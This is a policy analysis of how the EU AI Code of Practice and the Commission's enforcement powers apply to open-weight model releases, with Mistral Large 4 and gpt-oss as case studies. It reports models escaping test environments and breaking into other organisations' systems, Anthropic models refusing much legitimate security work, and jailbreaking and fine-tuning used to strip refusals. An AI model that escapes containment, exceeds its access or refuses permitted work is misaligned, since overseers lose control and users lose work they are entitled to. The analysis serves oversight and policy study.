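Signatories must choose safeguards that are robust enough against attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy" (Measure 5.1). The measure names two kinds of attack: jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model answers when it should refuse, and fine-tuning. Jailbreaking works on both hosted and downloaded models, but to fine-tune a model, an attacker needs either its weights or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service.

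The measure includes examples of safeguards, several of which depend on the developer keeping control of the model.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering the training data | Limits what the model learns | Same, but users may teach it the missing material |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | The developer runs the filter | Each user decides whether to run one |
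| Training the model to refuse | Works together with filters and account bans | Users can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Giving access in stages | The developer can widen or narrow access | Possible only before publication |
| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Possible | Possible |

The Code of Practice mentions withholding weights only in its example of staged access, which is one of eight options it lists. A signatory might limit an API to vetted users, widen access as it learns from monitoring, or not make the parameters available for download "initially", which leaves room for publishing them later.

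Under Appendix 3.3, the amount of testing required depends on why the developer says its weights are safe to publish. If the reason is that the model refuses dangerous requests, the argument depends entirely on those refusals, so the developer must test them thoroughly, including by fine-tuning the model. If the reason is that the model could not help an attacker much even without refusals, the quality of the developer's capability tests matters more.

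### Monitoring and security

Signatories also promise to monitor their models after release (Measure 3.5). A developer that runs a model on its own servers can analyse requests and answers with privacy-preserving techniques. When other people run the weights, it has to rely on outside evidence. It can search software repositories, malware and public forums for signs of use, pay people to report flaws, and set up reporting channels, all of which the Code suggests. A developer that publishes weights and also runs its own chatbot must include the chatbot in its monitoring. This would show it how some people use the model, but probably not how the people who most want to avoid notice use it.

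The glossary defines the monitoring period as ending when the model is retired "from being made available on the market". A hosted model is retired when its developer switches it off, but the end is less clear for an open-weight model because other sites may still offer copies after the developer deletes its own download page. The developer could argue that its monitoring ends when it stops supplying the model itself. However, the Code of Practice asks signatories to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours monitoring for as long as the copies matter to those risks.

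The developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code of Practice lists publishing weights as one way to provide access. This works well for the version that the developer was going to publish anyway. It would be a strange way to provide a version with no safeguards, which the developer can instead let evaluators use on its own premises or hardware.

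Under Commitment 6, signatories' security duties for a model last until its parameters are available for download or securely deleted. Even a developer that intends to publish the weights next month must guard them until then, because theft would pre-empt its decision. The commitment's minimum security goal includes protection against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them.

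A model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The exemption is based on marginal risk, the risk added to what existing models and other tools already make possible. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download. One company's decision to publish a model's weights can therefore reduce the commitments of every developer of a weaker model.

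The Code of Practice does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. If a model were worse than a downloadable one at programming but better at virology, its capabilities would be hard to call inferior. Since "model" in this chapter means one with systemic risk, the downloadable model used for comparison must apparently also have systemic risk. Article 55 has no such exemption from the cybersecurity duty, so a provider that uses the exemption depends on the Commission continuing to accept the Code's version of that duty.

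### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer can save some work if its new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or its provider must have completed the full assessment and sent a Model Report to the AI Office. In either case, there must be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. An open-weight model from 2024 can therefore qualify even if nobody has assessed it under the Code.

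The developer must know the reference model well. The Code assumes that developers know their own models well enough. To use another company's model as the reference, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the parameters. If a competitor has released its weights, the developer can download those but often can't get the rest of the information.

It then has to show, for the risk in question, that:

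- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference between the models would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

The differences that count include "affordances", which in Appendix 1.3.3 cover the context in which a provider makes a model available, including its release strategy. A developer would therefore find it hard to use a model offered only through an API as the safe reference for one whose weights it plans to release, even if the two had identical scores. An older open-weight model would be a better match. The official PDF includes affordances in the third condition, but *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition (Zacherl, 2025), omits them. Zacherl, a vice-chair of one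 of the working groups, asks readers to treat such discrepancies as his own errors.

A developer whose model qualifies does not need to use external evaluators before release or give outsiders free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk it has identified, the developer can also skip the regular updates to its Model Report. It must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, by which time the weights may have been public for a long time.

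### One model, two kinds of release

Suppose a developer trains a model above the 10^25 threshold and wants to sell access through a monitored service, then publish the weights six months later. This example covers only the risk of cyber-attacks, which the developer measures with 100 simulated break-ins. All figures except the threshold are invented.

In its Framework, the developer puts models that complete up to 19 break-ins in the lowest tier, 20 to 49 in the middle tier and 50 or more in the top tier. It will supply a middle-tier model only if safeguards prevent anyone who misuses it from completing 20 or more break-ins. It justifies this limit by arguing that existing tools already let an amateur do about as much.

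Without safeguards, the model completes 31 break-ins, which puts it in the middle tier. For the service, the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, filters inputs and outputs, and checks who its customers are. External testers spend four weeks trying to get round all this and manage 8 break-ins. The developer adds a margin of 5 for attacks that they may have missed:

8 + 5 = 13

This is below 20, so the developer determines that the risk is acceptable and opens the service.

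Suppose a developer has assessed a model and, six months later, considers publishing its weights. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its assessment if a model's affordances will change materially, and the glossary treats versions with different safeguards as different versions of the model. The developer should therefore assess the release separately before uploading the weights, even though the weights themselves have not changed.

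The filters and customer checks would stay behind on its servers. The testers now fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and train it further on code for exploiting software flaws. It completes 34 break-ins, more than the original did without safeguards. The developer also raises its margin to 8, since it will not be able to correct the copies:

34 + 8 = 42

This is more than twice the limit, so under Measure 4.2 the developer cannot publish these weights. Half a year of monitoring showed what customers tried to do through the service, but revealed little about what people could do by fine-tuning the model, because the service did not allow fine-tuning.

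The developer can keep the model on its servers, or it can change the model and try again. Suppose it trains a new version without most of the material on exploiting software. After the same attack, this version completes 11 break-ins. Adding the margin of 8 gives 19, just below the limit. The developer may publish the new version, though it might be less useful to people who defend networks. The developer must still protect the original weights because they are more capable than the published ones.

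A second developer has an identical model and gets the same results, but its Framework sets the limit at 45 because the developer argues that an amateur could not seriously damage critical infrastructure with a model below that level. Its total is 42, so it may publish the original weights. The Commission could reject either developer's justification, but both have defined measurable tiers, added a margin and acted on the result.

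### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code neither bans open release nor favours it. Publishing weights makes several safeguards useless and calls for a larger safety margin, so a highly capable model is harder to approve for open release. These effects hardly matter for a model that could not do much harm even without safeguards, and its developer avoids the cost of protecting the published weights. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which mostly determine which of these cases applies to a model.

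The obvious objection is that a company that wants to release a model's weights can define risk tiers that allow it. If a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define another above it, and might then also raise the level of risk it accepts. A company with strict tiers may also feel pressure to loosen them if a rival releases a similar model under lenient ones. The public may not be able to compare the two companies' tiers, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

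There are legal and scientific reasons why the drafters did not set the limits themselves. The Act sets no maximum level of risk, and the Commission insists that the Code cannot extend the Act's obligations, which a common ceiling on what companies may publish might have done. In a statement issued with the final text and reproduced by Zacherl, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", though they do not link these to the tiers. The science is also unsettled. A test that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may be useless next year, and a company can update its Framework faster than the Commission can update the Code.

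Signatories choose their own tiers but must justify them to the AI Office, which receives the full Framework. Their Model Report must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. When signatories update a Framework, they must record what they changed and why, so there would be a record if a company moved a limit shortly before a release. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the AI Act, so the Commission can reject tiers that it finds too lenient.

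These answers explain the lack of a number better than the lack of any minimum. For security, the drafters described a minimum in words, and every signatory must plan for attackers at least as capable as the ten professionals with €1 million. The Code is less specific about when a developer may publish weights. The drafters could have similarly described a level of help with a biological weapon at which nobody should publish them.

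The objection also gets stronger as the number of developers grows. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules. Their examples were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which has public weights. Officials could examine that many Frameworks one by one. But the chairs and vice-chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. With too few staff, the Office might discover a lenient tier only after the company had relied on it to publish weights.

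The Commission could narrow the companies' discretion without rewriting the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so the Office could publish examples of tiers it considers too lenient for open weights. The chairs and vice-chairs asked it for ongoing guidance of this general kind. The Commission has also promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027.

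## What open-weight developers have signed and how they have tested releases

Mistral, OpenAI and Google have signed the whole Code of Practice. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three Chinese developers of open-weight models, are also missing from the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The list had 21 names, plus xAI, on 9 September 2026.

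### Who has signed

The list of signatories has become shorter. Kroet (2025) reported some 26 in August 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names 27 for that December. By September 2026, eight of those 27 had left the list, while AI Studio Delta and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs had joined. The Commission does not explain the departures, but they probably matter little for systemic risk because the eight are obscure organisations such as Accexible and Lawise.

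The absence of the Chinese developers matters more. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* compared seven large models using scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Six were open-weight models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, none of which has signed. The seventh was a preview of Mistral Large 4, whose weights were due later that month. Five of the six Chinese models scored higher than Mistral's. Of these five companies, only Mistral has promised not to release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable.

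Meta announced in July 2025, a week after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Code does contain details that the Act lacks, such as 20 business days for most evaluations. Meta does not have to follow the Code, which is voluntary, but it still has to comply with the Act.

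A developer that refuses to sign the Code may still have a safety policy. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes Meta but not Mistral.

| Developer | Code of Practice | On METR's list of published policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Whole Code | No |
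| OpenAI | Whole Code | Yes |
| Google | Whole Code | Yes |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Not signed | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Not signed | No |

### What a signature changes

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The Commission's guidelines add that it will trust signatories more. The AI Office can check a signatory's conduct against the Code, which both sides already know. The Office also chairs a taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code consistently.

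A non-signatory has to explain for itself how it complies. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. If it tested a model using only its own staff, for example, it would have to explain why this satisfies Article 55 when the Code normally calls for independent evaluators too. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. xAI is a non-signatory for transparency and copyright, but not for the safety duties.

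Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The Act gives no formula for this, and signing does not change the maximum fine. A signatory that had kept most of its commitments would have a much stronger argument for a lower fine than one that had published weights after ignoring its own risk tiers.

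### What Mistral has published about safety

Mistral is the best test of the Code so far because it has signed every chapter and publishes the weights of its largest model. It does not appear to have published a Framework or a summary of a Model Report for Large 4. This does not breach the Code, which does not always require signatories to publish summaries. The case for a public summary seems stronger when the weights are public, because the people who run copies of the model have to choose the safeguards and need to know which risks to guard against.

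Other signatories have been more open. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, and includes a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI goes further in quantifying harm. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage in one incident. It applies capability tiers to each of the four risks that the Code requires signatories to assess.

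Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and received a failing grade, as did xAI and DeepSeek. Meta, the company that refused to sign, came fourth. The index depends heavily on what companies disclose, so a poor grade may partly reflect secrecy. The *Mistral Transparency Report* (December 2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that Mistral gave no information about its training data.

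### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model was on the market by that date at the latest, so Mistral had a provider's duties for more than three weeks before anyone could download the weights. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* gave 27 October as the planned date for the public release. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

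They came with a model card, a licence and Mistral's own test results. The licence, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, lets users train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. This restriction closely resembles one of the Commission's examples of terms that disqualify a model from being open-source. Although its weights are open, Large 4 therefore probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemptions, whether or not it carries systemic risk.

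Mistral's documents do not reveal whether it treats Large 4 as a model with systemic risk, as news.at points out. Outsiders can make a rough estimate from the hardware. According to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. StartupCafe's *Startup-ul francez Mistral lansează un nou model de inteligenţă artificială* rounds this to 4,000 and puts the training time at two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision usual for training. If the chips achieved half of that, the share in the Commission's own worked example, the total would be:

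3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

This is two and a half times the 10^25 threshold. The model would fall below the threshold only if the chips ran at less than about a fifth of their peak speed.

The true figure is probably lower than 2.5 × 10^25, though. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion of them for each token. At 6 × 52 billion operations per token, 2.5 × 10^25 operations would mean about 80 trillion training tokens, which is a very large number. Reaching the threshold takes 32 trillion, which is plausible for a model of this kind. Mistral then added three weeks of reinforcement learning, which also counts toward the total. Large 4 is probably above the threshold, but the margin is too small to be sure without Mistral's own records.

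If Large 4 did cross the threshold, Mistral could have argued to the Commission, with some evidence, that the model poses no systemic risk. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, gives Mistral's own figure of 41% for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. But Mistral also advertises Large 4 as one of the world's top five models for cybersecurity, which would weaken an argument that it is far from the frontier.

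If Mistral's model did not cross the threshold and the Commission has not designated it, the Code's safety chapter does not apply to it, and any testing Mistral did was voluntary. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public should eventually be able to check a model's status without calculating whether it crossed the threshold.

### What Mistral tested

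Between the preview and the release, security companies, vetted partners and state bodies red-teamed the model, attacking it to find its weaknesses. Computertrends reports that they used the same model with fewer restrictions and extended cyber capabilities. Signatories to the Code are expected to test that sort of version. Mistral says the exercise improved the model's performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, but the reports on the release include no findings about what the testers could make the model do.

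The testers also examined a model that was still being trained. Mistral wrote at the time of the preview that its reinforcement learning run was still going, as ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports. By 29 October, the model's score on Terminal-Bench had risen from 28% to 41%. Its score on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which combines three tests of finding, reproducing and fixing software flaws, had risen only from 50 to 51. The testers' conclusions about individual flaws may therefore still hold, but a better coding agent can carry out longer sequences of steps, which attackers also need. It is unclear whether anyone outside Mistral tested the final weights before they were released.

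Mistral's headline safety figure is a 96.6% refusal rate. News.at describes it as the share of malicious cyber requests the model refuses, while *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) describes it as an average over three benchmarks, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The second description is more likely right because it names the tests. Those tests cover many kinds of harmful request, so the average doesn't show how often the model refuses cyber-attack requests specifically.

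Even a perfect refusal rate would not show much about published weights, since users can fine-tune the refusals away. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its API do not automatically carry over to copies hosted by others, who must build their own. It adjusts its safeguards using live monitoring of its service, but this does nothing for copies already downloaded. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told reporters that "it's impossible to contain access" once a model is out.

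Mistral can argue more convincingly that its model adds little risk beyond that of models already available. On the Cyber Index, the preview scored 50, tying with one downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and trailing another, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 56. Attackers could therefore already download at least two models that were at least as capable by this measure. Large 4 scored highest on one of the three tests, in which a model reproduces a real flaw and then repairs it, with 82% against MiMo's 79%. That lead is small, and defenders need this skill as much as attackers do. But none of the three tests measures how much a novice could achieve with the model, which a risk tier under the Code might have to reflect.

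Stock also told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment, and that Mistral had expected this and prevented it. Loss of control is one of the four risks every signatory must assess. Mistral's containment does not come with the downloaded model, so anyone who gives the model tools and network access has to supply their own.

### OpenAI attacks its own model before release

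OpenAI, which published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, ran a more informative test for open weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers assumed that someone would misuse the weights and tried to find out how bad the result could get.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with its own o3, which was available only through OpenAI's services.

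The altered model did worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

The study is close to what the Code calls for when a developer argues that its model could not help an attacker much even without refusals. It compares the model both with a fixed level of danger and with models that were already downloadable, so a reader who distrusts one comparison can use the other.

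The gpt-oss testing is limited as evidence about the AI Act's hardest cases. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At half the chips' peak speed, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The researchers tested biology and cyber-attacks, not manipulation or loss of control, and could only try the training methods and tools of mid-2025. The Code asks signatories to be confident that risks will remain acceptable, but a release that looked safe because the altered model fell short of "High" could look worse once users had better tools to combine with it.

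OpenAI was also testing its own model, which it wanted to release. Outside experts reviewed the method, which helps. OpenAI's unusually good researchers and plentiful computing power made its attack a demanding test. A smaller developer that copied the approach with a weaker team might get a reassuring result simply because its attack was poor.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

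If a model is dangerous without its refusals, the developer needs a safeguard that survives fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested one candidate, which was to filter text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare those that had seen the material with those that had not.

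The filtered models knew much less about the topics that the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous biology, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to teach the missing material back, the models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to the study, safeguards added after training typically fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

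This is good evidence that filtering protects published weights better than refusal training does, but weaker evidence that filtering is enough. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 running at half its peak speed would finish in about seven hours. The hard part for an attacker would be collecting the text, and a state or a well-funded group could presumably collect more than the researchers used.

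The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. This matters more as developers sell models as agents that search, read and act over long tasks, as Mistral does with Large 4. The researchers concluded that developers need to combine filtering with other defences, and many of those defences stay on the developer's servers.

The result also may not carry over to a model with a trillion parameters. A much larger model may be able to infer the filtered material from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Testing this properly means training the large model twice, with and without the filter, which few developers would pay for.

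Filtering is also less suited to cyber risks than to biological ones. Few customers would miss the removed material about pathogens, but Mistral promotes Large 4 for finding and reproducing software flaws. Nolan reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, Hugging Face's security team switched to an open Z.ai model because Anthropic's models refused much of the work. A filter that made Large 4 useless to attackers would probably also have made it useless to that team.

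## Requests for information and evaluations of models

Mistral published Large 4 without disclosing its training compute, whether it considers the model a systemic risk, or what the outside testers found. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand this information and run its own tests on the model. Articles 89 to 92 of the AI Act cover how the Commission learns of problems and investigates them. According to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can use these powers without first opening proceedings that may end in a fine. The regulation contains the detailed rules on evaluations and on those proceedings.

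### Monitoring and complaints

Article 89 lets the AI Office take the actions necessary to monitor providers, including by checking whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. The Office needs no suspicion or complaint to start monitoring, and much of its information comes from the providers. The European Commission requires them to use a secure platform, EU SEND, to submit notifications of models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents. Signatories to the Code's safety chapter also send their Frameworks and Model Reports through EU SEND.

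Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, have a right to complain to the Office. A complaint must give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts, and explain which provisions the complainant believes the provider broke and why. Complaints are not binding, but Mondaq points out that they can supply the factual basis for a request for information. If the Commission opens fining proceedings after a complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the complainant comment.

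Only those who build on a model have the right to complain, so a company that builds on downloaded weights should have this right even without a contract with the developer. An independent researcher who finds that a published model gives dangerous help once its refusals are removed does not have it. The other reporting tools that the European Commission opened in August are not quite suited to this case either, because the general complaint tool covers AI systems, not models, and the whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers. The researcher can still write to the Office or try to interest a member of the Scientific Panel.

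### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the procedure for alerts from the scientific panel. More than half of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, must vote for an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from when the alert is complete to process it. The Office either begins to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93, after informing the AI Board, or closes the alert, and the panel cannot compel it to act.

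Panel members who need unpublished information from a provider must go through the Office. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise the request, and the request must show that the work cannot be done without the information. The Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the member leading the task and the contributors see the information.

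With an open-weight model, members can avoid much of this by downloading the model and running their own tests. An alert about a closed model must be based mostly on what its developer has published, on tests through the public service or on what the Office obtains. But running their own tests takes members time and hardware, and the Commission pays them only for tasks the Office requests. A member who prepares an alert on their own initiative is apparently not paid for it.

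### What the Commission can ask a provider

Article 91 allows the Commission to request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not need evidence of a breach to make a request. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is sent (European Commission, *Article 91*).

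For Large 4, the Commission could ask for the number of training tokens, the chip hours and the compute used for synthetic data. Outsiders can only estimate whether the model is above the threshold, but the Commission should be able to determine this from those figures.

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request as for breaching a provider's other duties. It has no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

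In practice, the Commission seems to give companies a second chance to reply. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that if a request goes unanswered, the Commission can send another, and that companies then risk a fine for not replying. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the first letters were titled "Simple request for information".

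Mondaq describes a similar division in the rules for AI systems. A company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer, and stricter rules apply to requests made by formal decision. Article 91 does not make this distinction for requests about models. A provider that ignored a first letter would probably get a second before any fine, but treating the first as optional would be risky. The difference may also matter to a provider that wants to challenge a request in court.

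### Evaluations and the access they require

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For models with systemic risk only, it may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. It must consult the AI Board in both cases.

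If the AI Office only wants to check compliance, it must request information from the provider before testing the model. It can test without first requesting information if it suspects a systemic risk. Before testing, it may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

When the Commission requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, the purpose and reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The Act mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 is much more specific. The Commission may ask for:

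- access through an API;
- internal access, up to every level that the provider gives its own employees;
- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model.

The access that officials request must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. If they only wanted to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests, they would struggle to justify a demand for access to the provider's whole server infrastructure. But if they wanted to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, they would have good reason to ask for an internal version without refusals. Whether they could also demand access to a model that its developer has not yet supplied to anyone depends on when the Act starts to apply to such a model.

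The Commission can set minimum technical requirements, including response times and the volume of requests the connection must handle. These requirements affect whether some tests are feasible, since a test with 10,000 questions would take a week at one question a minute. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, so a company that granted access but blocked the testers' account after a few hundred suspicious questions would probably be in breach.

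The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read the testers' questions, learn what officials suspect and train the model to pass.

These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission gained the power to demand access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

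### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may choose them through a public call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through an ordinary procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is probably the fastest option.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider. It also looks at their earlier work for the Commission and at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare their interests and maintain adequate security. A provider that doubts an expert's independence or qualifications can submit reasoned objections, but the Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally"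 prove that the expert lacks either.

The regulation requires the Commission to take into account evaluators' contracts with developers in the past year, but does not automatically exclude evaluators who have had them. Signatories to the Code of Practice must normally bring in external evaluators, so the organisations with the most experience of testing advanced models are likely to have had such contracts. The Commission would lose many of the few people who can do the work if it excluded them all, but providers could easily object to the results if it overlooked the contracts too readily.

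### Testing a model that anyone can download

The AI Office can download publicly released weights without the provider's permission, run them on its own machines and fine-tune them as an attacker would. The provider cannot see the prompts used in these tests, so it has no logging to disable.

| What the Office wants to examine | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to ordinary requests | Through the public service | On its own copy |
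| Abilities after hostile fine-tuning | Needs the provider | On its own copy |
| The model's internal workings | Needs the provider | On its own copy |
| Training data beyond the public summary | Needs the provider | Needs the provider |
| Unpublished results of internal tests | Needs the provider | Needs the provider |
| An internal version without safeguards | Needs the provider | Needs the provider, or the Office can try to make one |
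| A successor that is not yet public | Needs the provider | Needs the provider |

The Act does not specify whether testing a downloaded copy of a model counts as an evaluation under Article 92. For such an evaluation, the Office must consult the AI Board and have one of the two grounds listed in that article. The Office's general monitoring power probably covers at least simple tests, since any member of the public can run them. If the Commission meant to rely on the results against a provider, following the Article 92 procedure would be safer.

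Officials still need hardware. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission was building its own secure test environments in September 2026, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise.

Officials who only download the weights also miss evidence that can decide a case. If a developer argues that its weights are safe because it removed dangerous biology from the training data, officials can test the model and try fine-tuning it on the missing material, but they can't confirm what the developer removed without seeing the data or the filter. If fine-tuning doesn't make the model dangerous, the model may be safe, or the fine-tuning may have been done poorly. With access to an internal version that doesn't refuse requests, officials could compare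 its results with their own.

The developer's own test results also matter because the Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. Internal reports from before the release show what the developer knew when it decided to publish, while tests on a downloaded copy show only what the model can do now.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 three weeks after its powers began, but sources disagree on the date. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Euractiv published an interview on 26 August in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The interview is the earliest statement by the Commission itself. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives Monday 24 August,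 which is consistent with what Virkkunen said. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions.

One set of requests required some leading developers to explain how they protect their models against theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its release. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not responded to informal questions.

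It is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, but a Commission spokesman quoted by MLex gave the same figure for requests on safety, security and training combined. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, so some companies may have received both sets. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close contact with some for months.

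The Commission did not name the recipients, but a spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none replied immediately. The public therefore doesn't know whether any developer of a large open-weight model had to answer the safety questions.

The questions about theft and monitoring suit closed models better than open-weight ones. The question about outside evaluators is the most useful to ask an open-weight developer, because the answer would show whether anyone independent tested the final weights before they became public.

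OpenAI and Anthropic faced further questions because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Accounts conflict on when the Commission first asked about these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, describes the requests as already concerning the incidents. But in November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the August requests were about safety practices in general, and that the Commission had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November.

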